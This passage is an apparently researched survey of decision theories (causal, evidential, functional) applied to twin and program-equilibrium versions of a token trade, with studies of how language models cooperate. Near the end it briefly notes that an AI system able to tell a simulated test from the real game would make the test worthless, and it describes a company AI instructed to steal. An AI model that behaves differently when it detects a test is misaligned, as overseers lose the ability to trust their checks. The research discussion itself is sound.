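To test this explanation, the researchers separated the process into stages, using predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained a network only against random opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the first, drawing it into cooperating on unequal terms.
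3. They trained two such extorting networks against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more, first within games and then, as training continued, from one game to the next, until both cooperated.

Random opponents make it useful for a network to adapt during a game, and an opponent can influence a network that adapts. A network that can identify another learner from the start can use a separate, fixed policy of defecting against it, which probably explains the result of the second variation.

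The games always ended after 100 rounds, so the backward argument from a known last round applies in principle. Weis and colleagues argue that for networks this small, a 100-round game is effectively endless. More capable players who counted the rounds would have a reason to start defecting near the end, and the experiments don't show whether cooperation would last among such players.

Training by predictive policy improvement is also circular, because a network's predictions determine its choices, and its choices determine the games from which it learns to predict. Weis and colleagues use another fixed-point theorem to prove that, under certain continuity assumptions, there is a state in which no small adjustment to any network would improve its predictions of the games the networks produce. They don't prove that this state is cooperative or that training reaches it. With standard reinforcement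 learning, some pairs of extorting networks reached cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random numbers used to start training.

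## When the two choices are not independent

The procedures so far differ in how red forecasts what green will do, but all of them hold that forecast fixed while comparing giving with keeping. That makes sense if green would choose the same way whichever option red took. If the two players reason alike, this may be false, and some theorists then want to change step 4 of the causal procedure.

### The mirror token trade

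Soares tests step 4 with a token trade against a perfect copy of oneself. To remove every difference between the players, he suggests on Minding Our Way that the reader imagine writing a deterministic program that can't tell red from green and then plays a copy of itself. The two copies must make the same choice, so each gets $200 if they give their tokens away and $100 if they keep them.

A causal decision maker still keeps, because red's act has no causal effect on green's once the copy exists. Step 4 sets red's act first to giving and then to keeping, and uses the same probability p of green giving both times, so keeping is worth $100 more, as usual. This happens even if red knows that the copies will match. If red is then 95% sure of keeping, it sets p at 0.05, which makes giving worth $10 and keeping $110. The $110 includes a 5% chance of $300, an outcome that red knows cannot occur.

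According to Soares, the procedure goes wrong because it overwrites red's choice without taking into account that green's choice must equal it. The two choices are logically connected, although neither causes the other.

### Counting one's own choice as evidence

Evidential decision theory lets the probability of green's giving depend on red's own choice. Let c be the probability that green's choice matches red's, whichever option red takes. The expected payoffs are:

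- Giving: 200c + 0(1 − c) = 200c
- Keeping: 100c + 300(1 − c) = 300 − 200c

Giving is better when c is above 3/4.

| c | Giving | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $200 |
| 0.75 | $150 | $150 |
| 0.9 | $180 | $120 |
| 1 | $200 | $100 |

When c is ½, red's choice carries no information about green's, and keeping is $100 better under both the evidential and causal theories. One way for green to reach the threshold of 3/4 is to copy red half the time and toss a coin otherwise. In the $150 token trade, keeping is worth 150 − 50c, so the threshold falls to 0.6.

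### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind has only one chooser. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

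| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted, so a causal decision maker takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential decision maker expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and so takes one.

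David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them, with the other twin's choice in the role of the prediction. In the token trade, an evidential decision maker playing red gives only if doing so raises the probability of green's gift by more than ½. In Newcomb's problem, the certain gain is $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000, so the required rise is only one in a thousand, and a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time is accurate enough.

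### Evidence that should not count

Skyrms devised a case in which counting such evidence seems plainly wrong. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential decision maker gives up smoking if choosing to smoke would raise the probability of having the lesion by just over a tenth of a percentage point, even though giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion.

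Defenders of evidential decision theory can cite Eells's argument that reflection brings its advice into line with that of causal decision theory. Someone who already knows how much they crave a cigarette learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential decision maker who accepts this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which removes the theory's main attraction for those who think taking one box is right.

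They think Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem are different, and support this with a test that a causal decision maker can accept. Before the predictor acts, a causal decision maker would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same person would refuse a contract never to smoke, because it would have no effect on the lesion. The predictor bases the prediction on a model of how the agent decides, but the lesion does not depend on any such model.

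### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, in magazine columns collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), gave a more direct argument for cooperating. If a problem looks the same to every player, and all are equally rational and know it, they will reach the same answer. Each should therefore choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational, and in the token trade they would give their tokens.

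Superrational players choose by the same method, which may include randomizing. Suppose a lone keeper got $500. If each player gave with probability s, each would expect 100 + 300s − 200s² dollars. This is highest when s is 3/4, where each would expect $212.50, compared with $200 if both always gave.

The argument works only if the game is symmetrical, since otherwise there may be no "same choice" for the players to make, and only if both players are superrational. A superrational player who mistakes a causal decision maker for another superrational player ends the token trade with nothing.

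### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a theory that recommends both giving to the twin and smoking. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, much as a calculator's display is the output of addition. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Someone who learned that the sum was a different number would expect both calculators to show that number.

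The three theories can be written in the same form. Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, P the agent's beliefs, and G a graph of what depends on what. Each theory picks the act *a* that maximizes one of these expectations:

- Evidential: E(V | Act = *a*, Obs = x)
- Causal: E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x)
- Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

A causal decision maker applies the "do" operation from step 4 of the causal procedure to a physical act, while a functional decision maker applies it to FDT(P, G, x), a variable that stands for the output of the decision procedure wherever it runs. In the mirror token trade, both players' acts depend on that variable. Setting it to "give" makes both give, for $200, and setting it to "keep" makes both keep, for $100. In the smoking case, the lesion does not depend on the variable, so the lesion's probability stays the same and the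 agent smokes.

The functional and evidential theories can also disagree about an imperfect twin. Suppose green makes the same choice as red 90% of the time, but only because they grew up in the same town, and green decides by a different procedure. Knowing only this, an evidential decision maker gives, while a functional decision maker treats the match as mere correlation and keeps. Suppose instead that green runs red's procedure with probability b and otherwise keeps. For a functional decision maker, giving is then worth $200b and keeping is worth $100, so giving is better when b is above ½.

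### What each theory varies

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows these differences by adding nodes to the causal graph. Each variable gets a second node for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind a choice is the player's decision rule, so one arrow runs from red's rule to red's choice and another from green's rule to green's choice.

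A graph can connect the twins' rules in two ways. In a physical graph, their shared source code is a common cause, with one arrow to red's rule and one to green's. Changing red's rule in this graph means changing what red's machine does, which does not affect green's machine. In a logical graph, an arrow runs from red's rule to green's, because changing red's rule means changing what the source code does everywhere.

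| Theory | What it does to the graph | Effect on green's choice | Mirror token trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Treats red's choice as an observation | Changes, because the choice is evidence about the shared code | Give |
| Causal | Sets red's choice and cuts the arrow from red's rule | None | Keep |
| Functional | Sets red's rule in the logical graph | Changes, because green's rule is downstream | Give |

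Functional decision theory also chooses a rule without first taking account of what the agent has observed, a property that MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness and separate from the theory's logical arrow. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it predicts that the agent, seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential decision makers who see the million take both boxes, so they usually find the second box empty and receive $11,000 on average. A functional decision maker who sees the million takes only the second box, and receives $990,010 on average.

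An updateless version of causal decision theory also takes one box in this case. Against a twin it still keeps, because red's rule does not affect green's in a graph of physical causes. A functional decision maker therefore gives because of the logical arrow between the two rules.

### Players who may leak their intentions

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe how two players' choices can be linked even if the players don't reason alike. A translucent player believes that the other player might detect a change of plan and change plans in response. For example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing gains r, and being sued costs a larger amount L. Each firm believes that if it decided to sue, the decision would leak with probability ε and the other firm would then sue too. If Lε is greater than r, neither sues.

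In the token trade, suppose red expects green to give unless word leaks that red plans to keep, in which case green will keep too. If the probability of a leak is ε, giving is worth $200 to red and keeping is worth 300(1 − ε) + 100ε = 300 − 200ε dollars, so red should give if ε is above ½. A causal decision maker can accept this reasoning because red's decision can causally affect green's act through a leak.

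Halpern and Pass call a player rational if no alternative has a higher expected payoff, given what the player believes the others would do *if the player switched to it*. They then identify the options compatible with common belief in rationality when that belief would continue to hold after any player's switch. If switching never changes what the others do, these are the rationalizable options, as before. If switching may change what they do in any way, an option is ruled out only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. This test is repeated on the options that remain. In the token trade, giving is not ruled out, because its best result is $200 and the worst result of keeping is $100.

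### Equilibria for linked choices

For linked choices, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed replacing Nash equilibria with dependency equilibria, in which each player's choice is best given the conditional probabilities of what the others do. If both players are certain to give, the probability of green's choice given that red keeps is undefined, so Spohn approaches certainty through a series of beliefs that leave some doubt. Suppose both give with probability 1 − ε, both keep with probability ε, and they never differ. For any positive ε, giving is worth $200 and keeping $100. Giving therefore remains the better choice as ε shrinks to zero, which makes mutual giving a dependency equilibrium.

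Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on this idea. Their embedded agents predict their own acts along with everything else, so an agent's own act can change its beliefs about the others. They define two equilibria:

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's strategy is best according to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how the choices are linked, and nothing that happens in play contradicts those beliefs.
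- In an *embedded equilibrium*, the players also know each other's strategies and share one account of what a departure from them would indicate about everyone else.

Mutual giving in the mirror token trade meets both definitions. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the shared account treats the players as independent.

Their convergence theorem extends Kalai and Lehrer's to these agents, but also requires that the agents never give any of their own possible acts zero probability. Under these conditions, for any margin ε, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players are within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all started with the same beliefs, their play also comes within ε of an embedded equilibrium.

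Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two identical agents who don't know that they are identical and who care only about the current round. Suppose each starts with a 10% probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy was drawn independently from the same pool. Suppose also that 1% of the pool's strategies keep for as long as the other player does, and that half of the rest give on the first round, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. In the token trade, each agent gives once it puts the probability of facing a copy above ½.

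| Rounds in which both have kept | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 61% |

Both agents give from the fifth round on. If each had started with a probability below about 1%, they would have kept forever, which would also have been a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues favour a high starting probability because a world with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents. Cooperation here depends heavily on that preference for simple descriptions.

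### A sign or a cause

Causal theorists reply that giving is a sign that the twin gives, but does not cause the twin to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious". The argument holds even if the player is certain that the two choices match. A player who gives to a twin gets $200, but would have had $300 by keeping, because the twin would still have given.

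Critics usually ask causal decision makers why they aren't rich. Lewis and Joyce reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and that a causal decision maker who found the opaque box empty did as well as anyone could have in that position. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be unfair in this way. For example, a predictor could reward only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and this would be no reason to adopt that rule. But they say Newcomb's predictor responds only to which act the agent will take, regardless of how the agent chooses it.

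The charge of unfairness is harder to make in the mirror token trade, where nobody sets out to reward a way of thinking. The causal theorist can still say that each copy's partner was going to keep, and that giving to such a partner would have earned nothing. That is true of each act considered alone, but the pair would have had $400 instead of $200 if their shared program had given.

The two sides agree about choices made before the copying. If red can choose the program then, the choice causes what both copies do, so even the causal procedure selects a program that gives. According to the encyclopedia, a causal theorist can also accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that the act itself is irrational. The dispute is therefore about players who first consider the problem after the copy exists. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory can't be the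 right account of rational choice if, by its own standard, people should stop following it. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that it may be irrational to carry out a plan that was rational to make.

### When two procedures are the same

Functional decision theory needs an account of which other systems are running one's own procedure. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2019 critique that there may be no fact about this. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two machines compute the same function depends on what the sign means in that country, which nothing inside the machine determines. If it means "negative", they compute different functions, but if it means "positive", they compute the same function and write the answer differently.

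This hardly matters for two copies of one program, but it matters a great deal for two people who reason in roughly similar ways, because one description may count their reasoning as the same and another as different. The theory's recommendation then depends on which description is used.

Critics also ask what it means to suppose that a procedure has a different output. If red's program in fact returns "keep", then its returning "give" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Schwarz raises this objection and also argues that functional decision theory makes bad recommendations even where the supposition is clear enough. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none,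 and the man would not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible, and that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's procedure had a different output. But the mathematicians don't yet know the answer, whereas a player may be almost certain of their own choice. For now, the theory takes the graph of logical dependence as given. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can say, even in principle, how an agent would discover that graph by observation and experiment. They suggest that an updateless evidential theory would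 be an adequate substitute, since it needs only ordinary probabilities.

### Deleting the impossible outcomes

A reader of the Minding Our Way post proposed a simpler fix. A player facing a copy should rule out the two outcomes in which the copies choose differently, just as a chess program never evaluates illegal moves, and then apply the causal procedure to the remaining outcomes. These are $200 for giving and $100 for keeping, so the player gives.

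Other readers replied that this assumes the difficult part is already solved. The player needs a rule for which outcomes to strike out, and finding one amounts to recognizing logical connections. Also, only one outcome is possible in a deterministic world, so a player who struck out all the others would have nothing to choose between.

The proposal also fails when the match is less than perfect. If c is 0.999, all four outcomes are possible, so the player strikes out none of them and, following the causal procedure, keeps. One mismatch in a thousand would reverse the choice, although it changes the evidential value of each option by only 20 cents.

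### How often choices are linked

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that weaker versions of the cases with perfect copies and predictors arise whenever people deal with one another, which would make the dispute relevant to most people. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through facial expressions, posture and habit, and others act on what they see. This information need not be accurate, only correlated with what the person will do.

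Soares gives the example of a shy candidate at a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they then speak boldly or timidly. One who comes across as shy gets nothing for being timid and loses $10 by being bold, because the interviewer laughs. Once the first impression is made, being timid is never worse than being bold, and it saves $10 if the candidate seemed shy. But people who know they will be timid look shy from the start, so the candidate who reasons this way doesn't get the job.

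Briggs takes the opposite view in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, arguing that cases where the theories disagree are rare and can often be dealt with by changing some other part of the problem's description. The interview supports Briggs to some extent. If resolving to be bold makes the candidate look confident, a causal decision maker has reason to do so beforehand. Soares accepts that a causal decision maker would commit to boldness in advance, and that in many everyday cases the leaked information affects the payoffs too little to matter. The theories still disagree about what the candidate should do during the interview once the impression is fixed.

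Software provides better examples, because a company can run the same model on both sides of a negotiation. The two agents may then share a decision process, even if neither had an earlier chance to commit to a choice.

### What people do

In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma depend on what they know about the other player's choice. When participants learned that the other player had defected, 3% cooperated. When they learned that the other player had cooperated, 16% did. When they didn't know, 37% did.

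A causal decision maker who cared only about points would never cooperate. Kindness or fairness could explain the 16%, but then the cooperation rate when the other's choice is unknown should lie between 3% and 16%. Evidential reasoning fits the pattern better. A player who doesn't know the other's choice may take their own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate too, while a player who already knows it can learn nothing more about it from their own choice. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people act *as if* they could influence the other player, without really believing it. Many participants may also not have worked through the two cases one at a time.

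People cooperate more when their choices can influence what their partner does in later rounds. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models in that study cooperated more than people did and at similar rates in both conditions, and one cooperated in every round of both. A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a model is reasoning about how its partner's choices depend on its own.

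### What language models do

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied the link between the two choices by telling nine language models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten trials for each setting. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it was mentioned, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

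This may be because many models, in their written reasoning, read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They most often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, and occasionally that such a player would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the token trade's payoffs, cooperating is better above 50% on the first assumption and above 75% on the second. On a scale marked in tens, a model would therefore switch to cooperating at 60% or 80%, which are the two ends of the range in which the models switched.

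The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate decision maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but fell back to 0% above that. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level.

Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium that fits the first six models. Each player asks what would happen if they changed strategy and the other player made the same change with probability b, and otherwise did not change. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the players choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it, as Hofstadter recommended. In the token trade, mutual giving is the only such equilibrium once b is above ½, which is the same strength of link as c = ¾. Kundu and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a description of how the models behave, and accept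 that a causal theorist would reject it as advice.

A model that cooperates because of similarity needs to know whether the similarity is relevant. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized it as noise. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Another player could therefore exploit such a model by inventing a similarity score to persuade it to cooperate, then defecting.

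In an earlier experiment, models responded in a much less orderly way to being told they were playing themselves. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of different models play a game for 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a shared pot, and every contributed point gave each player 0.8 points. Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing another AI agent and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. A player facing a true copy would have a reason to contribute everything, because the copy would match each point and the player would get back 1.6 points for it.

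The models did not reason this way consistently. When told to put collective welfare first, all four contributed less if they believed they were playing themselves, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points a round on average. With neutral instructions, they contributed up to half a point more. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules each round, most differences shrank to less than a point, and some changed direction. The opponent's name affected how much the models contributed, but apparently not because they had worked out the consequences of both players making the same choice.

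## When players can read each other's programs

Suppose the organizer of the token trade asks red and green for computer programs instead of decisions. Each player writes a program without seeing the other's. The organizer then gives each program the full text of the other, runs both, and trades the tokens as the programs instruct. The payoffs are the same as before.

In the twin case, giving was at best a sign that the twin would give too. Here, green's program takes red's program as an input, so red's choice of program can cause green's program to give. The plain causal procedure counts this effect if the options in step 4 are programs instead of giving and keeping. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players choose programs.

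### Giving only to an exact copy

One simple program gives if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps. It can make this comparison because, as John von Neumann observed, a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. R. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Tennenholtz later built a general theory on it.

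| Red submits | Red's payoff if green submits the copy program | Red's payoff if green's program always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The copy program | $200 | $100 |
| Always keep | $100 | $100 |
| Always give | $0 | $0 |

If green submits the copy program and red submits any other program, green's program keeps, and red gets at most $100. The same holds with the roles reversed, so two copy programs are in equilibrium, and both players give even though the game is played only once.

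Always keeping is therefore no longer dominant. The copy program isn't dominant either, since green might submit a program that gives only to programs that always keep. Both players submitting "always keep" is still an equilibrium, because neither can get more than $100 by switching programs. So red again needs a forecast, this time of which program green will submit.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can support in any game. The players can reach any payoffs they could produce by choosing independently, including with mixed strategies, as long as each gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when that player replies as well as possible. Game theorists call this result a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

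In the token trade, each player's threat point is $100. If red gives with probability r and green with probability g, red expects 100 − 100r + 200g dollars and green expects 100 − 100g + 200r. If red always gives and green gives 60% of the time, red expects $120 and green $240. The players can achieve this outcome by submitting the same text, which contains instructions for each role and an order to keep the token if the other program's text is different. Red may dislike these terms, but would get at most $100 by submitting any other text.

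With more players, the common text also states how the others should punish anyone who submits something different. The players must all submit the same text, but the theorem doesn't indicate which of the many possible texts they will submit.

Even players who want the same outcome can easily fail to write identical programs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy program is enough to make both programs keep. Writing one in Python and the other in C++ has the same effect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each use an AI system to decide where to donate. The systems would probably have different code simply because the funds support different causes.

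A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but the list would cover only programs the programmer had anticipated. The copy program is safe to submit because it never gives to a program that keeps, but it seldom gives to any program.

### Giving when there is a proof

A more flexible program would look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will give to it. FairBot gives if it finds one and keeps otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never gives to a program that keeps.

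When two FairBots meet, both give. Each gives only if it can prove that the other gives, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them initially got it wrong.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both FairBots give. The argument then runs as follows:

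1. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that a proof that green's gives would make red's give, and the other way round.
2. A proof of p would include a proof about each program. Both searches would then succeed and both programs would give, which would make p true.
3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove "if p is provable, then p is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove p. Each search therefore finds a proof that the other program gives, and both programs give.

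Step 4 follows from Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then p is true". Logicians can construct such a sentence in arithmetic, much as programmers can write a program that contains its own text. Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of p. By step 3, p is then true. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, p is true, which is what L means, so it is a proof of L. Since L is provable, p is true, and the system can prove p.

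The result depends on which action requires a proof. The reverse program keeps if it can prove that the other keeps, and otherwise gives. By the same argument with the actions swapped, two of these programs both keep.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets the reverse program. Swapping "give" and "keep" throughout turns either program into the other. Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the swap also reverses what each program does, and the two must act differently. FairBot never gives to a program that keeps, so FairBot keeps and the reverse program gives.

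FairBot cooperates with a much wider range of programs than the copy program does. Two FairBots give to each other even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems. FairBot also gives to a program that always gives, although it could get $300 by keeping. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which gives only if it can also prove that the other program would keep against a program that always keeps. PrudentBot gives to itself and to FairBot, but keeps against a program that always gives.

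### Proofs of limited length

The original theory of FairBot allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs both give if k is large enough, and both keep if k is too small for any useful proof.

The result also covers pairs of different programs. Each program must give if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other gives, and that limit must grow fast enough with the length of the other program. Under some conditions on how the proof system encodes statements, any two such programs give to each other once their limits are high enough.

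Searching for these proofs is still impractical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters, too many for a program to check one by one. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their proof-based programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) add in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network.

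### Simulating the other program

Running the other program is much easier than proving something about it, but two programs that begin by running each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small random chance of giving outright. The program follows two steps:

1. With probability e, give.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.

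When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one gives without simulating. The simulation above it copies that gift, and so on up to the real programs, which both give. If e is 1%, the chain contains 99 simulations on average.

Suppose green submits this program and red submits one that always keeps. Green's program gives with probability e and otherwise copies red and keeps. Red's expected payoff is 300e + 100(1 − e) = 100 + 200e dollars, which is less than the $200 from mutual giving whenever e is below ½. If e is 1%, red expects $102.

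Red can't do better with a more subtle program either. If red's program gives to green's with probability q, green's program gives with probability e + (1 − e)q. Red then expects 100 + 200e + (100 − 200e)q dollars. When e is below ½, this rises with q, to $200 when q is 1. Two copies of Oesterheld's program therefore form a program equilibrium.

Its main weakness is that a program that always keeps can exploit it slightly. Against such a program, it averages $99 instead of $100 when e is 1%. Like FairBot, it also gives to a program that always gives.

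Cooper and colleagues show that the method breaks down with three players. If each program acts outright with probability e and otherwise simulates both of the others, each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2e more. This average is above one when e is below ½, so the process may never end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but seeing that opponent defect would not show whether it had defected first or was punishing the third player.

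One solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a threshold e. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates every program, itself included, on versions of the list with numbers removed from the front, which gives the simulated programs lower counts. The results form a history like that of a repeated game, and the program can base its choice on all of it.

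With a shared list, these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without one, no simulation-based method can support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. No one yet knows exactly which outcomes are possible.

### When simulating costs money

Often only one player can examine the other, and has to pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI system manage it. If the company cooperates, they split a $50,000 profit. If the company has instructed the system to steal, the company takes $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system first, and then trust it only if it cooperates. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

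| | Company cooperates | Company steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without checking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the option to simulate, Alice walks away in every equilibrium. With it, that equilibrium still exists, but there is another in which the company steals 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six, trusting blindly otherwise. At 7%, the expected loss from trusting blindly equals the cost of simulating. Because Alice trusts blindly one time in six, the company gains an average of $25,000 by stealing, the same as it gets by cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

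Making simulation slightly cheaper reduces how often the company steals in the new equilibrium. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her mixture has to keep the company indifferent and the company's payoffs have not changed.

The ability to simulate can also hurt the player who has it, as in another of their examples.

| | Green: Left | Green: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Red: Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
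| Red: Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is green's dominant option, so red chooses Down and gets 2. If green knows that red will simulate green's choice and reply to it, green does better with Right, because red will reply with Up. Green then gets 2 instead of 1, and red gets 1 instead of 2. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of trust games, but they also describe games where it harms both.

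All this assumes that the simulated system can't tell a simulation from the real game, or can't act on the difference. If the company's system could recognize the programmer's test, Alice's $7,000 would buy no useful information.

### Simulations inside simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), both players watch the same simulation of their own game before they choose. One simulation isn't enough to support cooperation, because players who have watched it know that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do.

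Suppose instead that the simulated players also watch a simulation before choosing, and so do the players inside that one. Each time the device is due to start another simulation, there is a small probability, say 1%, that it doesn't, so the chain eventually ends. The players see all the simulations below their own level, but they can't tell whether players at a higher level are watching them. Only the choices in the real game affect the payoffs.

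Suppose each player gives unless someone has kept in a lower simulation. A player who has seen only gifts has a 1% chance of being in the real game, where keeping would pay $300. In a simulation, keeping would make both players keep at every higher level, including the real game, which would then pay $100. On average, keeping is worth $102 and giving is worth $200, the same as for Oesterheld's program.

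Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less, so folk theorems for repeated games apply to it. Some of the equilibria are unfair. Red might insist that red keeps and green gives whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten, and threaten to keep forever if green refuses. Green would then average about $179 and red about $210, and green would still do better to accept.

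### Which programs spread

Some of these equilibria may be easier to reach than others. Duclaux and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player could submit one of eight programs, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, which they call DupocBot. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator lost 1. They used computer-checked proofs, largely written by language models, to work out how each pair of programs would act.

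The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which the players mix several programs, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

They then simulated populations in which programs became more common if they earned more than average. Starting from random mixtures of the eight programs, every population came to cooperate fully. With two more programs available, 97.5% did. The outcomes of two pairings in the original set depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the answer less favorable to cooperation, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. These results favor cooperation, but they come from small sets of programs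 that the researchers chose.

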